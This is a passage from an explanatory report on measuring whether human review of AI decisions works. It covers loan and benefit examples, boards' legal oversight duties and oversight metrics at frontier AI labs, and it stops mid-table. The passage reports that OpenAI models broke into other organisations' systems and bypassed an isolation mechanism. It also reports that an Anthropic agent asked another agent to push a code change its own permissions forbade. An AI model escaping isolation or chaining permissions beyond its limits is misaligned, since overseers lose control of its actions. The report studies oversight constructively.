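Officers might do worse than this and reverse more correct refusals than wrong ones. The agency would still owe claimants a hearing if the first premise is right. It would also bear the cost of the extra errors. An appeal cannot leave a claimant with a worse decision as long as officers can only confirm or reverse a refusal.

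Someone who holds the strong view of dignity may object that a refusal by software is disrespectful even if an appeal follows. The agency could meet this objection by having caseworkers check only the refusals, which would lead to 60 fewer wrongful refusals and 80 more wrongful payments than using the AI alone. So even the strong view gives the agency no reason to have caseworkers check approvals.

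The first decision still needs to be accurate when people can appeal. In the example, 80 people whom the AI wrongly refused never appeal, perhaps because they are ill or don't understand the letter. Michigan's unemployment agency had a much worse version of this problem. Crootof and colleagues describe how its software accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't reply, the software began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong.

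When a person had reviewed the accusation, the figure was 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers added. But 44% is a terrible result for a process that includes human review, and the agency needed a better fraud test as well as reviewers.

### Evidence for each purpose

If review can be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy, managers can defend any review by changing the reason whenever the evidence goes against them. Suppose the bank's figures show that officers add more errors than they remove. The head of lending could reply that the officers are really there to reassure customers. If a survey then showed that customers didn't care, the head of lending could say the officers are there for accountability.

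Each purpose of human review can have its own evidence. Managers should state the purpose and what would count as failure before they see the results. Several purposes are easier to test than accuracy.

**Appeals.** The agency can report how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many refusals officers reversed. Like an override rate, the reversal rate (20% in the example) is ambiguous on its own, so the agency can have independent experts re-decide a sample of appeals and a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

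An auditor can check whether the stated reason for a decision had any effect on it. If a refusal letter says the applicant's income was too low, the auditor can raise the income in a copy of the file and run the model again. If the model still refuses, income alone did not decide the case and the letter may be misleading. If an officer made the final decision, a second officer who hasn't seen that decision can judge the altered file.

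**Power to stop the system.** The bank can simulate a fault, such as an extra zero on every loan amount, and time how long officers take to notice it and have the model switched off. It can also check who has the authority to switch the model off at night, and whether anyone who did so in the past got into trouble for it.

Such tests are more demanding than a checklist. Laux says that a company can easily record that it instructed an overseer, but must test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions worked. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way, but recognises that businesses may find it too slow. A company could start by testing whether the review serves the purpose that managers most often cite to defend it.

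The strong argument from dignity is the hardest to test, because no outcome could show that a human decision is more respectful in itself. But it applies only if a person actually made the decision, and a caseworker who approves a refusal without opening the file has not made it. A board may still decide that human involvement is worthwhile, provided it knows the expense and the effect on errors. If the agency in the example has caseworkers check only refusals for this reason, it pays for their time and makes 20 more wrong decisions per 10,000 claims than the AI would alone.

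## What boards must oversee and what they are told today

Directors can ask for any evidence they like about human review, but few rules require them to ask whether it works. Most of the main rules require a company to set up an oversight process, give competent people a role in it and keep the board informed. Some also call for checks on the controls themselves.

### The Delaware duty to set up and heed a reporting system

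Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide when shareholders can hold directors liable for poor oversight. The main oversight duty is named after a 1996 case, *Caremark*. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways directors can breach it. They can fail to set up a reasonable system for getting information, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it or respond to warning signs, known as red flags. In both cases, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness.

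The ice-cream maker Blue Bell is the best-known example of a company whose board lacked an oversight system. A shareholder sued the company's directors after a listeria outbreak. According to JD Supra, a lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the complaint questioned how effective the board's reporting system was, not whether one existed. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2019. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular process for managers to report to it on food safety and no schedule for discussing the subject. Managers did report regularly on operations, and the company nominally complied with federal food-safety rules, but according to Gibson Dunn (2019), neither fact showed that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety.

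The standard is still modest. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court as saying the board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable system in place. The ruling only let the Blue Bell case go ahead. The trial, the first on a Caremark claim, ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system.

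A bank could be in a similar position to Blue Bell if its managers check the loan officers' work but never report on it to the directors. In *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, the law firm Akin Gump argues that boards must look at AI risk across the whole company, and that patchy oversight at the operations level is not enough. Law firms that advise boards have some interest in making the duty sound demanding. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

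### When the board had reports and the process failed

The Boeing decision of August 2026 is more relevant to a board that already receives regular reports on AI. After two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the company's board created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise. Managers presented safety risks at every board meeting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026).

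In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the bolts to repair earlier defects, never put them back, and made no record of removing them (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*).

Shareholders claimed that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. Ninety-five pages of their complaint described routine reports and presentations to the board and its committees. The court dismissed the case and treated those reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job. It also noted that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

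The volume of reporting counted in the Boeing directors' favour, even though work on the factory floor had gone badly wrong, because the court was judging their good faith rather than the quality of the company's repairs. By the same reasoning, directors who receive regular figures on AI sign-offs and discuss them seriously may be legally safe even if reviewers miss most of the AI's errors.

After the Boeing decision, fear of director liability is a weak reason for not measuring how well human review works. A company's lawyers might worry that if a report shows loan officers introducing more errors than they correct, shareholders could later call it a red flag. But the court refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, and it required a red flag to be sufficiently similar to the disaster that followed. A general finding that review adds little would probably be too remote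 from any particular failure, although a report that officers keep approving unlawful refusals would not be.

Larkin and colleagues note that directors may use their judgement about business risks but have no discretion to break the law. Suppose a seeded-error test shows that officers miss half of the planted mistakes in interest rates. The board could decide, for good reasons, to tolerate that for a while, but it could not tolerate refusals that break lending law.

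In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Matera argues that AI changes how directors show good faith, because AI systems now help determine which risks people notice. For example, if software picks the loan files that managers examine, directors may need to ask what it leaves out. Matera doesn't expect AI to change the legal standard.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

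The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They cover uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

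Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor how the system operates and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that built its own loan model would have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

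Neither article explicitly requires anyone to count the errors that reviewers catch, miss or introduce, though the word "effectively" in Article 14 leaves some room for argument. A provider can hardly know that people can oversee its system effectively if nobody has tested them. But a provider could also argue that its training materials, clear screens and stop button make effective oversight possible.

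Article 15 of the Act does require the provider to state the AI system's own accuracy in the instructions for use. A bank that buys a loan model would therefore receive an estimate of how often the model alone is wrong, but not of how often the bank's decisions are wrong after review. The bank could check whether its override rate is above the limit of twice the model's error rate, but passing this test would mean little because the provider's figure may not hold for the bank's own customers.

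The six-month minimum for logs is also too short to measure lending results, because many loans default later than that. A company that deletes its logs as soon as the general rule allows could comply with Article 26 but lose the data it needs to evaluate its reviewers. The bank's directors should ask how long it keeps the original drafts.

### Bank supervisors and the results of overrides

US bank supervisors used to ask banks for something close to a measure of human added value. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. They recognised that model users will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. They told banks to evaluate the reasons for these overrides and track how the overrides performed, so counting them alone would not have been enough.

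The supervisors also told banks that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently did better than the model, often meant the model needed revision. In the earlier example, officers corrected 180 errors in unusual cases and introduced 30. A manager might present this as proof that the bank should keep its officers. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would also ask what information about foreign income the officers used that the model lacked, and try to build it into the model. If that worked, human added value would fall because the AI had improved. A board that rewards managers for high human added value could therefore discourage them from fixing the model.

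The guidance also set out wider testing, in which banks were to compare a model's output with actual outcomes. Senior managers were to report regularly to the board on significant model risks. The guidance did not include a comparison with the AI working alone, and banks still could not know whether refused applicants would have repaid. But a bank that followed it would have had much of the data it needed.

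In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with revised guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. A US bank that uses a language model to draft loan decisions therefore has no model-risk guidance written for that model, although it must still run its business safely. Its board could adopt the old expectation about overrides as internal policy.

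The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. They give the board a larger role, in which it should approve the bank's framework for managing model risk and receive regular reports on how that risk compares with the level it has accepted.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

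Six frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable models, made a newer promise about their boards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the signatories alongside President Trump as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

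Brockman is OpenAI's president. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is not on the list. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The Accord has four layers of "controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

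1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

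The structure resembles the three lines of defence in banking, with an outside auditor added. Its most useful feature for directors is that the committee receives reports from the people who run and check the controls, so it would not have to rely on a chief executive's summary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A committee with its own line to the safety teams would be more likely to hear such warnings.

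The Accord comes closer to requiring performance evidence than the Delaware duty does, since two sets of auditors have to check the controls. How much they learn depends on what the company intended the controls to do. Suppose a developer's policy is that no risky command from an AI agent may run without a person's approval. An auditor could confirm that every risky command that ran had been approved and conclude that the control operates as intended, even if reviewers approved almost all the dangerous ones. If the policy were that review must stop at least 90% of dangerous commands, the auditor would need to test reviewers on commands already known to be dangerous or safe. The board committee can make the audits much more informative by insisting on such targets before the auditors start.

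Controls can also fail even when they are in place. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. But OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it as a regulation, and Stan reports that it has no penalties or timeline. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

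The promise could still have some legal weight. If a Delaware company signed it and never formed the committee, shareholders might cite that failure as evidence that its directors had not tried to set up a reporting system. The shareholders would have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with binding parts of the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale.

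Signatories of that chapter agree to make someone clearly responsible for each part of the work. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks, and named managers own those risks. Other staff support and monitor their work. Internal reviewers, and outside ones where appropriate, give the board or another independent body assurance that the company's processes are adequate. Signatories also agree to provide enough staff and money, and to encourage a culture in which people can raise concerns.

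"Adequate" is a stronger test than "operating as intended", because a control can work exactly as designed and still be too weak. It is also vaguer. The Code does not specify what share of failures human overseers should catch, or require a comparison with the same controls running without human overseers. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, although Zuckerberg later drafted the Accord.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards against catastrophic risks work, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law does not prescribe a board committee. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

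One provision does send information directly to the board. Large developers must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a valuable check on managers' summaries. For instance, an engineer could report that reviewers approve an agent's requests without reading them. But a quarter without reports would be weak evidence that review works, since employees can only report problems they have noticed.

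### What boards receive now

Public information about board oversight of AI mostly concerns who is responsible. A review of companies' disclosures in 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that the audit committee oversees cybersecurity at 78% of companies. An analysis by the accounting firm EY, reported by CIO Dive, found that companies most often assign AI oversight to the audit committee too.

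Investors want to know more, but much of what they ask for is also about process. According to EY, they ask which committee oversees AI, what relevant experience its members have, who from management briefs the board and how often, and how directors learn about the subject. A company could answer all these questions without knowing whether any of its reviewers' overrides were right.

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body that also trains directors, advises boards to demand frequent and forward-looking reports on technology. Its guide, *Director Essentials*, describes an insurance company whose board heard from lawyers about AI lawsuits over bias and data leaks. Another company put its directors through a simulated crisis over an AI discrimination claim, which revealed gaps in its procedures. The simulation is more useful because it tested how people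 would respond, but neither example would show a board how often staff correct the AI.

PwC's figures showed that few directors think well of the AI metrics they receive. But PwC and EY both sell companies advice on AI, so they benefit when boards feel they need more help. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to the quality of the data. A director could be pleased with a page of sign-off rates that someone who understood its limits would score poorly.

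In 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI, for their auditors. The firms had processes for certifying a tool before anyone used it, and they could track how widely their staff used it. But they did not formally monitor how the tools affected the quality of audits.

The review covered only one industry and one kind of tool, and it looked at the effect of the tools rather than of human review. But the six firms, which include PwC and EY, check other people's figures for a living. If they had not measured the effect of their own tools, a typical bank or retailer has probably not measured the effect of its reviewers either.

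### How far the rules require proof

The rules differ in what they require and in how much evidence they ask for.

| Rule | Status | Process required | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | Binding | A reporting system that the board monitors | None specified, but directors cannot consciously ignore red flags |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Systems that people can oversee, and competent overseers with authority | No measure of human review specified |
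| US bank guidance of 2011 | Replaced in April 2026 | Validation and monitoring of models | How overrides performed |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Controls, internal and external checks, a board committee | Whether controls operate as intended |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Clear responsibility for risks, up to board level | Assurance that processes are adequate |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | A published safety framework that the company follows | A description of how third parties assess safeguards |

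None of these rules requires a company to compare its results after human review with the results the AI would get alone. For ordinary companies, the UK data protection regulator's expectations come closest among current rules, because they include testing samples of reviewed decisions and reporting the results to senior management. But a company could still report how many reviewed decisions were wrong without finding out whether the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes.

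Lawmakers have reasons to regulate the review process rather than its results. A court that judged directors by results might blame them for bad luck, and no single catch rate would make sense for bail decisions, loans and computer code. But a rule could require companies to measure the effect of review and report it to the board without setting a minimum score. The 2011 bank guidance did roughly that for overrides. The main objection is expense, since a small firm with a few dozen AI decisions a month could spend a lot on measurement and learn almost nothing. Exempting low-volume and low-stakes uses would answer much of this objection.

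Until such a rule exists, a board can meet most of its formal duties with evidence that the company has an oversight process and takes warnings seriously. But to decide whether to keep, change or stop the review, it also needs evidence of how well the review works. Directors will usually have to ask for that evidence, because managers can comply with most of these rules without collecting it.

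## Measuring oversight in companies where AI does AI research

Companies that develop the most capable AI now use AI to write much of the code and do a growing share of the research for its successors. The amount of work that people are supposed to check can therefore grow much faster than the number of people checking it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but a person or an AI still has to check those lines, and the company says human code review has become a bottleneck.

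Missed errors may also spread further in these companies. A loan officer who approves a wrong draft affects one customer, while an engineer who misses a bug in training code may affect a model that later writes and reviews other code.

### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and development, and with what effects. They define oversight as understanding that process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. Their main concern is the oversight gap:

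oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They don't give the gap a unit, but hours of review can illustrate it. Suppose a company produces 1,000 code changes a week, each needing half an hour of checking, and its engineers spend 400 hours checking them. The company needs 500 hours, so the gap is 100. If output grows eightfold and nothing else changes, the company needs 4,000 hours and the gap is 3,600. If AI reviewers could reliably handle 90% of the changes, people would have 800 left to check, taking 400 hours, and the gap would close. Hours are a rough measure, since an engineer who doesn't understand a change can spend half an hour on it and achieve nothing.

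Chan and colleagues think automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI that makes fewer errors than people needs less checking, and it leaves detailed logs. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, or on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. AI may also produce results that people struggle to follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. Even a company with enough people for oversight may skip it to save money.

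The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much value human reviewers add. Reviewers at a company with a huge gap may still do a lot of good on the few changes they review.

### Trials of people, AI and mixed teams

Five of the 14 measures matter most for judging human review. The table gives Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each one is and how sensitive the results would be if a company shared them.

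| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time spent on oversight | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defect rates by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

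In the trials, people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI do the same research tasks. The mixed teams follow rules set in advance, which might allow people to review the AI's output, redirect the AI, or take over part of the task. Human added value is the mixed team's result minus the result of AI alone. But this is evidence about oversight only if the people mainly oversee the AI. If they and the AI do separate parts of the task, a better result shows that the people helped, but the improvement may have come from their own research rather than from checking the AI's work.

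The main expense is recruiting experts and designing matching tasks. If a company already has results for people alone, adding the AI costs little. Chan and colleagues warn that test tasks are tidier than real research, that results depend on the tasks and the people's skill, and that human performance is hard to reproduce from one year to the next. They also expect some companies to dislike the results. Marketing AI agents is harder if mixed teams do much better than AI alone, and the public may worry about jobs or about losing control of AI if AI alone does better.

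Anthropic has published partial comparisons of human and AI researchers. In April 2026 it reported an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. No team combined people and agents, so the experiment can't show whether a person checking the agents' work would have helped. METR's trial of programmers compared people with and without AI but didn't test the AI alone.

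Another Anthropic test shows how much results depend on which cases are chosen. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64% of cases. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, these rates mean the AI would do better in more than half of all decisions only if researchers went wrong in over two thirds of them. Anthropic says the 64% is not a like-for-like comparison of human and AI judgement.

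### High-stakes decisions and researchers' time

At an AI company, decisions such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model matter far more than any single code change. Chan and colleagues propose a short survey for each such decision. Staff would record whether the AI suggested the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it.

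A company could add these questions to its existing approval forms, but it would first have to decide which decisions to include. The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey doesn't record whether the decision was good, so a recommendation that people adopted unchanged is as ambiguous as an approved loan draft. Chan and colleagues rate the results as highly sensitive because they reveal strategy. That is a reason not to publish them, but a weak reason to keep them from directors. If the survey covers only a few decisions a year, a board committee could read the answers one by one and learn more than it would from a percentage.

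To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would use software to sort their on-screen activity into categories, including ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, and work with AI, such as giving it instructions or reviewing its output. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each category. This should get easier because AI can do the sorting, but employees may reasonably object to software that monitors their screens. The software also misses thinking done away from the computer and doesn't measure how hard someone is concentrating. The shares can shift because the company's priorities changed, and they are hard to compare between people with different skills or problems.

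A company also needs to compare the share of time its researchers spend on oversight with the amount of work its AI produces. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours a week reviewing 100 AI-written changes, or six minutes each. A year later, the same person spends 20 hours a week reviewing 800 changes. The time spent on oversight has doubled, but each change gets only a minute and a half.

### Defect rates by level of oversight

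Defect rates come closest to showing how well oversight works, and Chan and colleagues say measuring them would take companies the most effort. A company would randomly sample AI output, such as proposed code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it and how closely, how much AI helped with that review, what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. It would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

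A bug in code is fairly easy to define, but experts can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and a mistake may surface only years later. Many outputs are partly human and partly AI, so the company needs to label who wrote what. One company may count a quick glance as a review, while another counts only a detailed audit. The tests that find defects later were built to catch human mistakes, so they may miss more of the AI's. Companies will also hesitate to share the results because they could show that oversight is poor.

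People usually review riskier work more closely, so closely reviewed work can have more defects than the rest even when the review helps. This may be the most serious problem, and Chan and colleagues don't list it.

In this invented example, a company adds 1,000 AI-written changes to its code, 800 routine and 200 risky. After a light review, 2% of the routine changes and 20% of the risky ones still contain a defect. A close review halves both rates. Engineers choose which changes to review closely, and they include most of the risky ones. The last two columns show what would happen if software chose at random instead.

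| | Close review, engineers choose | Light review, engineers choose | Close review, random | Light review, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 1 defect in 100 | 14 in 700 | 4 in 400 | 8 in 400 |
| Risky changes | 16 in 160 | 8 in 40 | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| All changes | 17 in 260 (6.5%) | 22 in 740 (3.0%) | 14 in 500 (2.8%) | 28 in 500 (5.6%) |

When engineers choose which changes get close review, those changes have more than twice the defect rate of the others. A manager who saw only the bottom row might conclude that close review does harm and cut it. With random assignment, both groups contain the same mix of routine and risky changes, and the bottom row correctly shows that close review halves the defects.

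Comparing routine changes only with routine ones, and risky only with risky, would also give the right answer here, because the example has only two kinds of change. In practice, an engineer may notice that a change labelled routine touches something delicate and spend an extra hour on it. The label doesn't include that information, so the comparison would still be unfair. Random assignment balances unrecorded differences as well as recorded ones.

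The company also has to look equally hard for defects in both groups afterwards. If closely reviewed code tends to run in the most heavily monitored systems, more of its defects will be found. The company should count only the defects that remain after review. If it includes those that reviewers found and fixed, a good reviewer will raise the defect rate.

Few companies would want to give 100 risky changes only a light review. They could instead keep the usual review for every change and add a second reviewer for a random half, which would measure the value of the extra review. To find out what people add to AI reviewers, a company could give every change the same AI review and randomly choose which changes also get a human review. Telling 2.8% from 5.6% reliably takes about 800 changes per group, by the formula for two separate groups. A company where AI writes most of the code should reach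 that number quickly, though it may wait months for the defects to appear.

### Lists of what AI may do without approval

A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take and how much human review each needs. It could cover changing the code behind live products, starting training runs, releasing models and accessing sensitive data. The company would record the usual rule for each action and any notable exceptions.

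This is the easiest of the five, since a company that uses AI agents has to make these decisions anyway. It is harder to choose categories that are specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare across companies. A detailed list could also reveal security weaknesses, so Chan and colleagues suggest a summary is safer to share. A long list of unsupervised actions isn't necessarily bad, because a very reliable AI needs less supervision. A strict list is also little evidence of good oversight if managers grant exceptions freely or people approve requests without thinking.

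Agents can also combine their permissions. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes an agent that investigated faults in live systems. It could read logs, write documents and post messages, but not change the code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review caught this. A list of each agent's own permissions would not have shown that the first agent could bring about a code change through the second.

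Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with permission lists, time tracking and the survey of high-stakes decisions. Including the survey is odd, because they rate it no more feasible than defect rates. A company that follows the advice will learn how much oversight takes place well before it learns whether it works.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about code review

No frontier developer appears to have published defect rates by level of review, the share of time its researchers spend on oversight, or a survey of AI's role in its high-stakes decisions. None appears to have published a trial comparing AI research done by AI alone with the same research done under human review. However, Anthropic has described its code review in some detail.

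Several AI agents review every proposed code change, each for a different kind of problem. According to Clinton, Anthropic sorts its code by risk and keeps human review for regulated or truly critical parts, and in some codebases a person must approve every change. When AI approves a change, the system logs the AI's reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in what Anthropic calls shadow mode, in which a person must approve its comments until staff trust it. Staff also insert malicious changes to test whether the reviewer catches them.

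Human checks of AI approvals could produce useful figures if Anthropic corrects for checking high-risk changes more often. Suppose AI approves 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk changes. People check 45 of the low-risk ones and find one bad approval, then check 50 of the high-risk ones and find five. The raw rate is 6 in 95, or 6.3%. But each low-risk check represents 20 changes and each high-risk check represents two, so the best estimate is 30 bad approvals in 1,000, or 3%. Anthropic has not published either rate.

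It has also reported that the share of proposed changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, which Clinton attributes to making the agents prove their findings are valid. That requirement should reduce false alarms, but these figures don't show how many comments were right or how many defects the agents missed.

The company also ran its automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is good evidence that AI review can catch errors that people let through. But all of those bugs had already got past the checks used at the time, so the test could only measure what the AI would have added. It couldn't measure how many bugs the AI would have missed that human reviewers caught. A board considering whether to replace human review would need both numbers.

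Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, and treats this as evidence that the code works. The models have improved a great deal, which may well explain the drop, but the correction rate would also fall if busy engineers checked less, just as a bank's override rate would.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is harder to analyse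 so rigorously, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour.

A safety case could be a good place for evidence of how well oversight works. If OpenAI argued that a training run is safe partly because people review what the model does, it would have to show how often those people notice a problem, not just that they are there.

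OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. During research it runs in a closed environment, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a performance figure that a company can test with a drill, but it leaves out the time people or monitors take to notice that something is wrong, which could be far longer.

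Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. There appears to be no public figure for how many problems the human reviewers catch or how often a staged review has held a model back.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, which doesn't necessarily mean it sees the data behind them. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer, so these roles may change.

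### Anthropic's risk reports and the bodies that receive them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report has to discuss how effective the safeguards are. The company's own experts write it, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development can go ahead.

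They have to send the report, the staff criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after that. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The board and the Trust usually don't have to approve the report, but their approval is necessary when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

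Sending the staff criticism along with the report is valuable because directors can see where the company's own experts found the argument weak. The board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy. As signatories of the White House Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised a board committee that hears directly from auditors.

In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The risk may still have been very low, but a director who had read only Anthropic's report might have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

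According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report said Claude had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, but had not yet doubled its speed. The company's clearest tests no longer show improvements in its models because the models already score near the top. Measurements of real work, such as defect rates, therefore matter more.

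The policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers models that have crossed a threshold for automating AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can demand a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

Anthropic also commits to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the right people received every risk report on time without testing whether anyone's oversight had prevented an error.

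## What a board report on oversight performance should contain

A board report on AI oversight should help directors decide whether to keep, change or stop a review. Figures that couldn't affect that decision can stay with managers. Newman (2026) similarly describes metrics that cannot change behaviour as noise in *Board-Level Metrics for Measuring AI Accountability*.

| Item | What it helps directors decide |
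|---|---|
| Cases handled and reviewed, by type | Whether use of the AI has outgrown its approval or its reviewers |
| Wrong decisions by the AI alone and after review | Whether to keep the review |
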